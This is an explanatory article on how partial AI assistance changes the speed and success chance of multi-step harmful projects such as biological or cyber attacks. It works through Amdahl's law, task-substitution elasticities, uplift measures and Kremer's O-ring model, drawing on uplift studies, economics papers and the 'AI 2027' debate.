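# How partial AI assistance affects the success of multi-step harmful projects

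## What uplift means and why Amdahl's law suggests it is small

Building a weapon or carrying out a complex cyberattack takes many steps, and an AI system may help with some of them while leaving the others as hard as before. Researchers, governments and AI companies use *uplift* to mean how much better an actor does with AI than the same actor would do with other available tools. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, when one part of a process gets faster, the time the rest takes limits the overall gain. This suggests that AI help with only part of a project provides little uplift.

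### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is measured against a *baseline*, which is what the actor would achieve without AI. Suppose a person finishes a task in ten hours with a search engine, and in eight hours with a search engine and AI. The uplift is the two hours saved, a 1.25-fold speed-up, however impressive the AI's answers look by themselves. Comparing AI with no tools at all would overstate the uplift, because it would credit AI with help the search engine already provided.

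*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that an early study, in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan a biological attack, had no internet-only group. The study could therefore show that the chatbots gave relevant answers, but little about what those answers added. A later experiment at the research organisation RAND included such a group and found that the teams with AI did not write significantly better plans, but that result is now old. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a planning trial with the same kind of comparison, in which people with the company's newer models scored much higher than those with the internet alone.

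The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift experiments. One of them pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured gain is relative to the tools people already had. As free AI models improve and AI spreads into ordinary software, each new model adds less to what people can already do. Another interviewee compared this to the frog in slowly heating water, because each increment looks small even though the total gain since plain search engines may be large.

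### Steps and projects, ratios and differences

*Step uplift* is uplift on one step of a project, in speed or in chance of success. *Project uplift* is uplift on the whole project, in total time or in chance of finishing. The two can differ greatly. If AI cuts a six-day step to three days, it doubles that step's speed. But if the rest of the project takes 54 days, the total falls only from 60 days to 57, so the whole project is about 1.05 times as fast.

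A change in the chance of success can be stated as *relative uplift*, the ratio of the chances with and without AI, or as *absolute uplift*, the difference between them. A rise from 1% to 3% is a threefold relative uplift and an absolute uplift of two percentage points. A rise from 40% to 60% is only a 1.5-fold relative uplift, but an absolute uplift of twenty points. If a hundred actors try, the first rise adds two successes on average and the second adds twenty.

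*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that, on biology problems done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The ratio alone doesn't show how large the absolute gain was, since it fits a rise from 2% to about 8% as well as one from 20% to about 83%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nevertheless propose the ratio as the main measure, because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. They accept that the ratio is infinite if the actor could not do the task at all without AI, since the baseline is then zero. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning flag for a new capability, which seems sensible, but it does not show the size of the increase. A rise from zero to one in a thousand gets the same score as a rise from zero to one in two, whereas the absolute difference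 distinguishes them.

For Amdahl's law, a more important distinction than any of these is between finishing a project sooner and finishing it at all. People often confuse the two because "AI makes this easier" can mean either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 AI models for a set of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. On one task the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, but only 5.2% of that group (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group (five people). With so few people finishing, these rates are weak evidence about completion in either direction, but they could not have been inferred from the six-day difference.

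### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law began as an argument about how to build fast computers. Amdahl (1967) was responding to people who expected future computers to rely on many linked processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing work were for data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but would hardly cut it to a third. Halving it would still leave a fifth of the original work to be done in sequence, so the machine could never run more than five times as fast, however many processors shared the rest. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

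His paper contains no equations, but the formula is easy to derive. Let a project take time T. Let s be the *time share* of the tasks that AI speeds up, meaning the fraction of total working time they took before AI arrived. Those tasks took sT. If they now go b times as fast, they take sT/b. Everything else still takes (1 − s)T. The new total is T × ((1 − s) + s/b), and dividing the old time by the new one gives:

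overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/b)

As b grows without limit, s/b approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its maximum, 1/(1 − s), which depends only on the part of the work that AI does not assist.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a software engineer who spends four hours of the day writing four documents and four hours writing four pieces of code. If AI doubles the speed of coding but doesn't speed up the documents, the same work takes six hours instead of eight. This is a 1.33-fold speed-up, which matches the formula for s = 0.5 and b = 2.

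For example, a project might have ten steps of ten days each, or 100 days in total. AI speeds up six of the steps 1.6-fold and doesn't affect the other four. Then s = 0.6, and the speed-up for the whole project is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.6), or about 1.29.

| Speed-up on the six steps | Days for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1.6-fold | 77.5 | 1.29 |
| 2-fold | 70 | 1.43 |
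| 5-fold | 52 | 1.92 |
| 10-fold | 46 | 2.17 |
| Unlimited | 40 | 2.50 |

The gains flatten quickly. Going from tenfold to unlimited help on the six steps saves only six more days, while extending the tenfold help to a seventh step would save nine. Past a certain point, making the AI better at the same tasks saves less time than enabling it to do one more kind of task.

### The argument applied to misuse

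The strongest form of the argument about harmful projects is that AI supplies information and plans, but a physical weapon also requires materials, equipment, practical skill and time to do the work. On this view, these requirements make up most of the project and AI's advice reduces none of them, so even a perfect adviser would leave the project nearly as long and as hard as before.

This argument is stronger than one based on the weaknesses of current models, for two reasons. First, it does not depend on how good the AI is. If information and planning make up two of the ten steps, even a perfect AI could make the whole project at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. Second, the internet already helps with those two steps, so the speed-up over that baseline may be modest even there. If that speed-up, b, is 1.6, the whole project goes about 1.08 times as fast, and higher AI scores on biology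 tests would not change either figure.

Peppin and colleagues make the best-known version of this case, though without the formula. They argue that access to information is typically an early stage in a long chain, and that no harm can follow until someone completes the later physical stages, where the need for specialist training and well-equipped laboratories remains a formidable barrier. Similarly, a US National Academies report quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* says that specialised biological AI tools do not necessarily lower the barriers between a design on a computer and a physical product. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more guarded. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it finds that AI can lower some barriers, but that practical obstacles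 leave substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk.

Amdahl's law supports this argument less than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, Amdahl had a measured share, a housekeeping load that had stayed near 40% for about ten years, and the misuse argument has no such figure. As of late 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that linked AI's help with information to success at the later stages. Second, Anthropic disputes the premise that AI's help stops at planning, arguing that a capable model can answer questions while the work is going on, including some about *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that written instructions leave out. If Anthropic is right, s is larger than assumed and the ceiling is higher.

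The other reason is that Peppin and colleagues draw a conclusion about likelihood. They say that even with better access to information, an attack may remain unlikely because so much else has to go right. That may well be true, but Amdahl's formula cannot establish it, because the formula describes only how long a task takes and doesn't include the chance of success.

### What the law assumes

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, so any quarrel with the conclusion has to be a quarrel with what goes in.

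Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed set of tasks. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged this assumption using results from a machine of 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. In three applications the sequential part took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time, for which the law's maximum speed-ups are roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's team reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they had let the problem grow. People who get a bigger machine usually run a finer simulation in the same time rather than the old calculation faster, and the sequential part hardly grows. Gustafson measured how much more work fits into a given period, which is a different question from Amdahl's and often the one users care about. An actor with AI might likewise choose a different project, or a different route to the same end that has more of the steps AI is good at.

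A related assumption is *fixed proportions*, meaning that every project needs the same amount of each task and more of one cannot make up for less of another. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a commentary on research into AI coding tools, compares this to car production, where making tyres faster yields no extra cars if chassis are still made at the old rate. Where people can shift effort between tasks, the gain is larger. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows that for someone who divides their time sensibly, Amdahl's figure is the lower bound on the gain and b is the upper bound. For the ten-step project with 1.6-fold help, the gain is between 1.29-fold and 1.6-fold. The exact figure depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

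The size of the untouched share is also uncertain. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* points out that published estimates of how much knowledge work must stay human come from studies of how people currently spend their time. Nobody has measured the minimum the work requires. A step may take ten days today only because no one has had a reason to shorten it. Amdahl himself remarked that it is hard to foresee how engineers will get past a bottleneck, and that historically they had got past each one in turn.

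The formula assumes *unchanged quality*, meaning that AI makes a step faster without changing its result. This assumption is easier to overlook, but a better plan can save work in later steps, and a plausible but wrong one can waste weeks of work.

Finally, Amdahl's law measures only how long a task takes, on the assumption that it will be finished. That assumption is reasonable for a computer program but odd for a harmful project by an inexperienced actor. If the actor would never have finished without AI, there is no unaided time to divide by the time with AI. If every step has to work, the project's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, which behaves very differently from a sum of days.

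### The dispute over "AI 2027"

These assumptions came into play in a 2025 argument on the discussion site LessWrong about "AI 2027", a forecast of how AI might come to surpass human beings. "AI 2027" first estimates how long the remaining research would take people working without AI tools or larger computers. The median estimates add up to well over a century. It then divides these times by the speed-up expected from AI at each stage, which reduces the total to a few years. The expected speed-up is fivefold once AI can do all the coding, then 25-fold, 250-fold and eventually 2,000-fold.

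In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objected that AI research consists of many different activities, such as collecting data, designing tests and supervising training runs. To speed up research 250-fold or 2,000-fold, AI would have to accelerate practically every one of them. By Amdahl's formula, a 250-fold speed-up is impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at its old pace, and a 2,000-fold speed-up is impossible if even 0.05% does. Newman added that in practice the law often starts to limit gains when engineers try to make a system merely twice as fast.

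The forecast had already addressed this objection. In its example, carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, so Amdahl's law seems to cap the gain at twofold. But if AI chooses much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double. This reply drops the assumption that the quality of the work stays the same. Newman accepted that it could work for two factors that multiply, but doubted that progress in dozens of different activities combines so conveniently.

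In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one defender of the law imagined 200 activities, ten of which AI barely helps. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can go at most 100 times as fast. A sceptic replied with a different case, in which 199 activities take people one year each, side by side, and the last takes a century. An AI half as good as people at some of the 199 but a hundred times better at the slow one would finish everything in two years. The response was that real research does not depend on a single slow task, which is a claim about research and not about the formula. The same issue arises in misuse, because the steps of a real project, unlike those of the ten-step project, may differ in length. Help with one step may therefore save little time or a great deal, depending on whether that step is the long one.

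An objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt changed Newman's mind. Greenblatt pointed out that the forecast defines each stage by what AI can do at its weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" must outdo the best people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work, so by definition no slow human step remains to limit the speedup under Amdahl's law. Greenblatt offered pure mathematics as a clearer example. With a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, progress should speed up more than a thousandfold, because the copies can do everything the originals did. Greenblatt thought the supply of computing power for experiments might still hold AI research back, but that critics would have to argue for that limit directly.

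In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that the law would limit progress once AI had reached each stage. Much of his worry remained, but it was now about reaching the stages, which may take AI longer if they demand such broad ability. He also still wondered whether fixed supplies of computing power, data and human expertise would allow such enormous speed-ups. Both sides agreed on the formula throughout but disagreed about which activities belong in s and whether any would be left outside it.

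Greenblatt's defence does not support expecting large uplift from partial help, because it assumes that AI covers everything, and in the ten-step project AI leaves four steps alone. The forecast's point about better experiments still applies. Suppose AI speeds up the six steps 1.6-fold, as before, and also produces a plan good enough to make half the work in the other four unnecessary. The six steps take 37.5 days and the four take 20, so the project takes 57.5 days and the overall speed-up is 1.74-fold. The ceiling on the speed-up rises from 2.5-fold to 5-fold, although AI has not made any of the remaining physical work faster.

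## When effort can move between tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but people can usually change the proportions. When one kind of work becomes easier, they do more of it, and the extra can sometimes replace work that is still hard. Economists have long modelled this to work out how machines affect wages and growth, and the same mathematics gives a range for how much partial help can speed up a project.

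### Task-based models

In a *task-based model*, the output of a firm or an economy comes from many separate tasks, each of which people or machines can do. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 2003 paper by David Autor and co-authors, who built on a 1998 model by Zeira. In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and Autor widened it to cover technology that makes workers better at a task, makes machines better at it, moves it from workers to machines or creates new tasks. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed the model further. In their version, automation shrinks the range of tasks left to people, while new tasks add to it.

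The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that the firm in such a model decides how much machinery to use, how much labour to use, and which of the two does each task. The last choice depends on costs, so when AI improves, some tasks move from people to machines and the firm reorganises the rest of the work around them.

The effect on output then depends on where the freed labour goes. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model for simulating AI's economic effects, covers two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. One person working through a project is close to the first extreme, because they can use the hours saved on planning for practical work, though they may lack the skill for it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model's set of tasks is simple and fixed, and that real tasks may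 complement or replace one another in complicated ways.

### A formula that includes Amdahl's law

The elasticity of substitution, e, summarises those complications in one number. If a given amount of one task takes 1% less time relative to the others, a person who divides their time sensibly will do about e% more of it relative to the others. At e = 0, the proportions never change. At e = 1, the person does more of the faster task but spends the same share of time on it as before. When e is above 1, the person shifts time towards the task that AI helps with, and when e is below 1, towards the tasks that are still slow.

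A formula for the overall gain can start from economist Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem, known as *Hulten's theorem*. For a very small speed-up, the percentage gain in output equals the task's time share multiplied by the percentage speed-up. If a task takes 10% of someone's time and becomes 1% faster, output rises by 0.1%. The elasticity doesn't matter here because such a small change gives people little reason to move time between tasks.

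With a large speed-up the time share itself changes along the way. Suppose AI makes the task b times as fast. The person does b^e times as much of it relative to everything else, but each unit takes only 1/b as long. The ratio of time on this task to time on the rest therefore changes by a factor of b^(e−1). Adding up all the small gains between no speed-up and b, each weighted by the time share at that point, gives the formula that Cunningham uses:

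output with AI / output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × b^(e−1))^(1/(e−1))

Here s is the time share before AI arrived. Setting e = 0 gives 1/((1 − s) + s/b), which is Amdahl's law. At e = 1 the exponent divides by zero, but the result approaches b^s as e approaches 1. As e grows without limit, the result approaches b.

Cunningham calculates the effect of a fivefold speed-up on tasks that took 10% of the time. The table adds the share of time those tasks take afterwards and the result for the ten-step project, in which AI makes six of the ten equal steps 1.6 times as fast.

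| Elasticity | Output gain, fivefold help on 10% of time | Time share of those tasks afterwards | Speed-up of the ten-step project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 8.7% | 2% | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 5% | 1.31 |
| 1 | 17.5% | 10% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 1.36 |
| Unlimited | 400% | 100% | 1.60 |

The gain in the first case ranges from 8.7% to 400% because the person's use of time can change so much. With fixed proportions, the fast task takes up only 2% of the person's time and the slow ones take up the rest. With perfect substitutes, the person does only the task that now goes five times as fast. Reallocating time helps the ten-step project much less, because its speed-up is modest and already covers most of the work. Even an elasticity of 2 shortens the project only to 73.5 days, compared with 77.5 under Amdahl's law.

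The elasticity matters more for the argument that even a perfect AI adviser, helping with two of the ten steps, could make a project at most 1.25 times as fast. That limit assumes an elasticity of 0. For elasticities between 0 and 1, the cap rises to (1 − s)^(−1/(1−e)), which is 1.56 at e = 0.5. At an elasticity of 1 or more there is no cap, and better AI always speeds up the project further.

### Estimates of the elasticity

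Most of the evidence on elasticity concerns whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a value of 0.3 for tasks in the US economy. They base this on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour, which almost always find elasticities below 1, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, such figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

They also cite the share of business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power became far cheaper and more plentiful. That share should have risen if computing could easily stand in for everything else. At an elasticity of 0.3, perfect help with two of ten steps would make a project at most 1.38 times as fast.

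An economy-wide average is a weak guide to any single project, though. Even within software work, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates 0.25 between AI-written code and human review, while Kwa (2026) infers 0.5 or more for AI research.

The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index shows how much this uncertainty matters. Anthropic estimated that use of its Claude models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade if the elasticity between the tasks in each occupation is 1. With the same data, the estimate was 0.7 to 0.9 points at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 points at 1.5. In one of the report's examples, AI may help teachers prepare lessons faster, but the hours they spend with students stay the same.

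Many forecasts avoid the problem by applying Hulten's theorem directly. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu's result was under 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel got 0.7 points by changing some of the empirical inputs. The theorem is exact only for tiny changes. Researchers who extend it to large ones usually assume an elasticity of 1, which gives the 17.5% in the table for fivefold help on 10% of the time. That is about twice the figure from Amdahl's law and less than half the figure for an elasticity of 2.

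### Three measures of uplift

So far s has meant the share of time a task took before AI. A researcher who observes people already using AI sees the share afterwards, and the pattern reverses, so that a higher elasticity implies a smaller gain. If the fivefold help applies to tasks that take 10% of the time *after* AI arrives, Cunningham calculates a gain of 40% at an elasticity of 0 and only 8.7% at an elasticity of 2. With fixed proportions (an elasticity of 0), tasks that still take 10% of the time at five times the speed must have taken over a third of it before. With an elasticity of 2, they took only a small share before, and people spent more of their time on them once AI made them faster. Someone who knows both shares and the speed-up can calculate the elasticity.

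Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, turn this into three measures of what AI does for one person:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster the person could do their pre-AI work with AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer the work they now do would take without AI.
- *Uplift in value* is how much more they achieve, after rearranging their time.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, uplift on old tasks is the smallest of the three and uplift on new tasks the largest.

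In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, spending four hours on each activity. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the same work takes six hours, so uplift on old tasks is 33%, the figure Amdahl's law gives. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they produce four documents and eight pieces of code. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pieces of code, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, a 41% uplift.

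The proof uses only these numbers. With AI, the engineer could finish the old day's work in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything. That would raise value by 33%, so the engineer's best choice must raise it by at least that much. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours, for two-thirds of its value. The work the engineer actually chose was worth at least that much, so the new value is at most 1.5 times the old one. Economists have used the same argument, with prices in place of hours, to put limits on changes in the cost of living since the 1920s.

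The gap between the measures widens as the AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. In a second example from METR, a piece of code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. For the same engineer using the same AI, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

These results depend on the assumption that people know how much AI helps them and choose their tasks well. METR warns that people act on how much they *think* AI helps, that they may spend time now learning a tool for later use, and that there is no single correct way to divide work into tasks. Any of these could reverse the order. An inexperienced actor on an unfamiliar project seems especially likely to misjudge which AI help is worth using.

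### Cadillac tasks

The gap between new-task uplift and uplift in value is largest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call *Cadillac tasks*, work that people do a lot of only because AI has reduced the effort it takes. The name comes from an imagined technology that lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota. Someone who then buys a Cadillac does not gain the difference between the two cars' old prices, because they would never have paid the old price for a Cadillac.

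One of the two researchers started building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt, which cut the time per app from months to minutes. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day with a chatbot on literature reviews that would otherwise take eight hours. Without the chatbot, those reviews and the rest of an eight-hour day's work would take about 16 hours, but whether the day's output is worth nearly twice as much depends on how well extra reviews can replace other work.

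In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, respondents reported that AI increased their speed more than the value of their work, as the theory predicts. The median reported speedup on tasks was threefold, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4-fold and twofold. The sizes of these estimates are unreliable because they are self-reports from people who chose to answer, and in an earlier METR experiment developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The gap between the answers is more informative than their sizes because the same people gave both.

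Cadillac tasks can also go unnoticed within a category of work that looks unchanged. Anthropic researchers estimated in 2025 that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. They combined a fivefold speed-up on observed requests with the share of work those requests seemed to cover, which was 11% when weighted by wages. METR objects that people bring a chatbot the requests it handles best. Translating one paragraph may go five times as fast without the rest of a translator's work speeding up as much.

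The same mistake is easy to make about a harmful project. Suppose an actor uses AI to write twenty alternative plans that would each have taken a week without AI. The new-task uplift is very large, but if the project needs only one plan and the first was good enough, the other nineteen do not improve its chance of success.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Cunningham and Whitfill reason that the apps had little value, since nobody had built them before. That reasoning fails for an essential step in a project. If an actor never attempted the step because it would have taken ten years, this shows only that the whole project was not worth ten years to them. If AI cuts the step to a month, they may gain the value of the whole project.

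### Substitution when every step is compulsory

The engineer can write more documents and less code, or the reverse, because more of either is useful. A project with compulsory steps needs each step done once, and extra work on the plan does not replace a missing component. The elasticity of substitution between whole steps is therefore zero, and Amdahl's law is the right formula for the time they take in sequence.

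There is more freedom inside a step. Jones and Tonetti treat the whole economy in this way. Their set of tasks never changes, but people invent new procedures for doing them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A step in a project may likewise allow several methods, or a trade between its parts, such as more careful preparation in return for fewer failed trials. (Switching to a different route with different steps is a further kind of substitution.)

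Suppose each of the four steps that AI has so far not affected in the ten-step project consists of two days of preparation and eight days of hands-on work, and AI now makes the preparation four times as fast. With no substitution between the two parts, preparation shrinks to half a day and each step takes 8.5 days. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the actor spends 0.9 days on preparation, which accomplishes as much as 3.6 days did before. The extra preparation cuts the hands-on work to 7.2 days, so each step takes 8.1 days.

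| Help with the four remaining steps | Days per step | Days for the whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 77.5 | 1.29 |
| Faster preparation, elasticity 0 | 8.5 | 71.5 | 1.40 |
| Faster preparation, elasticity 0.5 | 8.1 | 69.9 | 1.43 |
| Faster preparation, elasticity 1 | 7.6 | 67.8 | 1.47 |

Most of the improvement comes from AI being able to do part of the work in these steps. Substitution adds less, because preparation was only a small part of each step. Economic history offers similar evidence. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate is rough, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, but it suggests that extending help to more tasks matters far more than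 improving it on a few.

AI can spread to a new task without taking over all of it. Li and colleagues studied tasks that computer vision could do and found that firms would often save most by having AI do part of a task and people do the rest, because the last gains in accuracy are so expensive. A step labelled "physical" or "hands-on" may therefore include diagnosis, measurement and record-keeping that AI can speed up, so the label is a poor guide to how much of the step's time belongs in s.

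How far one part of a step can replace another is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the size of the speed-up. Cunningham warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the savings are large, and compares the problem to a machine that turns lead into gold. Nobody makes pipes or pans out of gold at today's price, and a small discount would not change that, but a 99% fall in price might. Similarly, people may keep doing the same practical tests when simulations get slightly faster, and start replacing tests with simulations only once a simulation takes minutes. Some hands-on work cannot be replaced, however fast the other tasks become. Better preparation can save someone from repeating a three-day process, for example, but the process itself still takes three days.

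### The upper limit and the assumption behind it

Cunningham's formula never gives a gain larger than b, the speed-up on the tasks that AI helps with, however freely effort moves. If AI made *every* task b times as fast, the same work would take 1/b of the time, and helping with only some of the tasks cannot save more. In the earlier example, the ten-step project exceeded its 1.6-fold limit and went 1.74 times as fast only because AI's better plan also halved the work in the other four steps. Halving the work is equivalent to a twofold speed-up on those steps, so the limit in that example is 2.

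Cunningham and Whitfill assume that doubling all inputs doubles output. This lets them treat "the same result in less time" and "a better result in the same time" as a single quantity. The limits on the time needed to reach a fixed result hold without this assumption, because they involve comparing only different ways of reaching that result.

The assumption is essential when the output is the quality of the result or the chance of getting one. The engineer's value was the square root of documents times pieces of code, which doubles when both double. Without the square root, AI's help with code raises the value of a day from 16 to 32, a gain of 100%, which is twice the uplift on new tasks. If AI also halved the time for documents, value would quadruple, although no task had become more than twice as fast. In *O-ring production*, the success chances of all the steps multiply in the same way,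 so modest help with several steps can raise the chance of finishing by a larger factor than it raises the chance of success on any one step.

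## When every step must work

In a standard economic model of production, the steps' chances of success multiply, and partial help has a very different value than it does under Amdahl's law.

### Kremer's model

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer studied products that can become nearly worthless if any one of several tasks is done wrong. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, to malfunction. The quality of the shuttle's thousands of other components did not prevent the accident.

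Kremer gives each task a quality, q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives on average when a particular worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who always loses 5% of the value. It could also describe one who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the model is

expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

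where n is the number of tasks and B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. For a project that either succeeds or fails, q is the chance that a step works, and the formula reduces to

chance of finishing = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another and that more workers can't make up for lower skill, just as a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

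Under this formula, improving one step raises the value of improving all the others. If AI raises one step's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the project's overall chance rises by two percentage points when the rest of the project has a 20% chance of working, and by eight when the rest has an 80% chance. In Kremer's model, firms that already have good workers therefore bid the most for another one, and skilled people end up working together. Halving the quality of two tasks cuts both output and the benefit of improving any other task by 75%.

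In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, Benzell and Fradkin (2026) think this logic fits a single person's work very well, a firm fairly well and a whole economy much less well, because an economy can reorganise around a weak link. In the 1980s Americans went into space on the shuttle, but there are now several other ways to get there, each with different weak points. One actor following one plan is much closer to the case the model describes.

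### The ten-step project

In the ten-step project, AI made six steps 1.6 times as fast, and Amdahl's formula gave an overall speed-up of 1.29. Now suppose each step has a 50% chance of working without AI, and AI raises this to 80% on the same six steps, which is again a 1.6-fold step uplift.

Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and AI raises that chance to 0.8 on six of them. Without AI, the chance of finishing is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1% (one attempt in 1,024). With AI, it is 0.8⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 1.6% (one in 61). The project uplift is (0.8 / 0.5)⁶, or nearly 17-fold.

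The ratio does not depend on the four unaided steps at all. Their chances appear in both products, so they cancel when one is divided by the other. The absolute gain depends on them heavily:

absolute gain = chance that all the unaided steps work × (chance that all the aided steps work with AI − the same chance without AI)

The next table keeps AI's help the same and changes only the unaided steps.

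| The four unaided steps | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All certain to work | 1.6% | 26.2% | 16.8-fold | 24.7 points |
| All at 50% | 0.10% | 1.6% | 16.8-fold | 1.5 points |
| Three at 50%, one at 1% | 0.002% | 0.033% | 16.8-fold | 0.03 points |
| One impossible | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

"17-fold uplift" would accurately describe each of the first three rows, although the absolute gain in the first is about 800 times that in the third. In the last row, no amount of help with the other steps makes a difference.

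The formula limits how much partial help can achieve, as Amdahl's law does. Even if AI made the six aided steps certain to work, the project would succeed only 6.25% of the time, which is the chance that the other four steps all work. So if the unaided steps have low chances of success, the formula supports Peppin and colleagues' view that an attack may remain unlikely. But the relative increase can still be very large. Perfect help with the six steps would make success 64 times as likely, whereas Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 2.5-fold.

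The formula also changes which improvements to AI matter most. In the time calculation, tenfold help on a seventh step saved more time than unlimited help on the first six. When every step must work, raising the six aided steps from 80% to 100% makes success 3.8 times as likely, while raising the seventh from 50% to 80% makes it only 1.6 times as likely. More reliable help with familiar steps can therefore increase the chance of success more than help with a new one, unless the new step was very unlikely to succeed without help. If the seventh step started at 1%, raising it to 80% would make success 80 times as likely.

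Percentage points are thus a poor guide to how much each step contributed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and divided the credit for a change among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's multiplicative gain. Suppose AI raises one step's chance of success from 10% to 40% and another's from 50% to 100%. The second step gains more points, but the first step's chance quadruples while the second's only doubles. Together, these gains multiply the overall chance of success by eight, and the first step gets two-thirds of the credit.

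Small gains on steps that already go well are easy to overlook. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates for steps where the chance of success without AI was at least 85%. AI could improve the chance of success on any one of these steps by a factor of at most 1.18, but improving four of them could raise the overall chance of success by a factor of as much as 1.9.

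### Which chances to multiply

Splitting a project into more steps lowers its calculated chance of success unless the analyst also raises the chance assigned to each step. Kremer points out that a waiter could be doing one task with a quality of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Both descriptions give about the same product. But if an analyst divides each of the ten steps in two and still assigns 50% to every one, the calculated chance of finishing falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million, although the project has not changed.

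A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), considers how finely to divide a project into steps. Small steps have advantages. Experts can judge a narrow question more easily, and AI benchmarks usually test narrow skills, so their results are easier to match to small steps. But a detailed list of steps inevitably leaves out some ways of succeeding, which an expert might have allowed for when judging a larger step as a whole. Experts may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that the combined estimate describes a project that couldn't exist. Murray and colleagues exclude steps that are merely useful, and steps whose causes of failure an earlier step already covers. Including either kind would multiply the estimate by an unnecessary factor below one, making the project look harder than it is.

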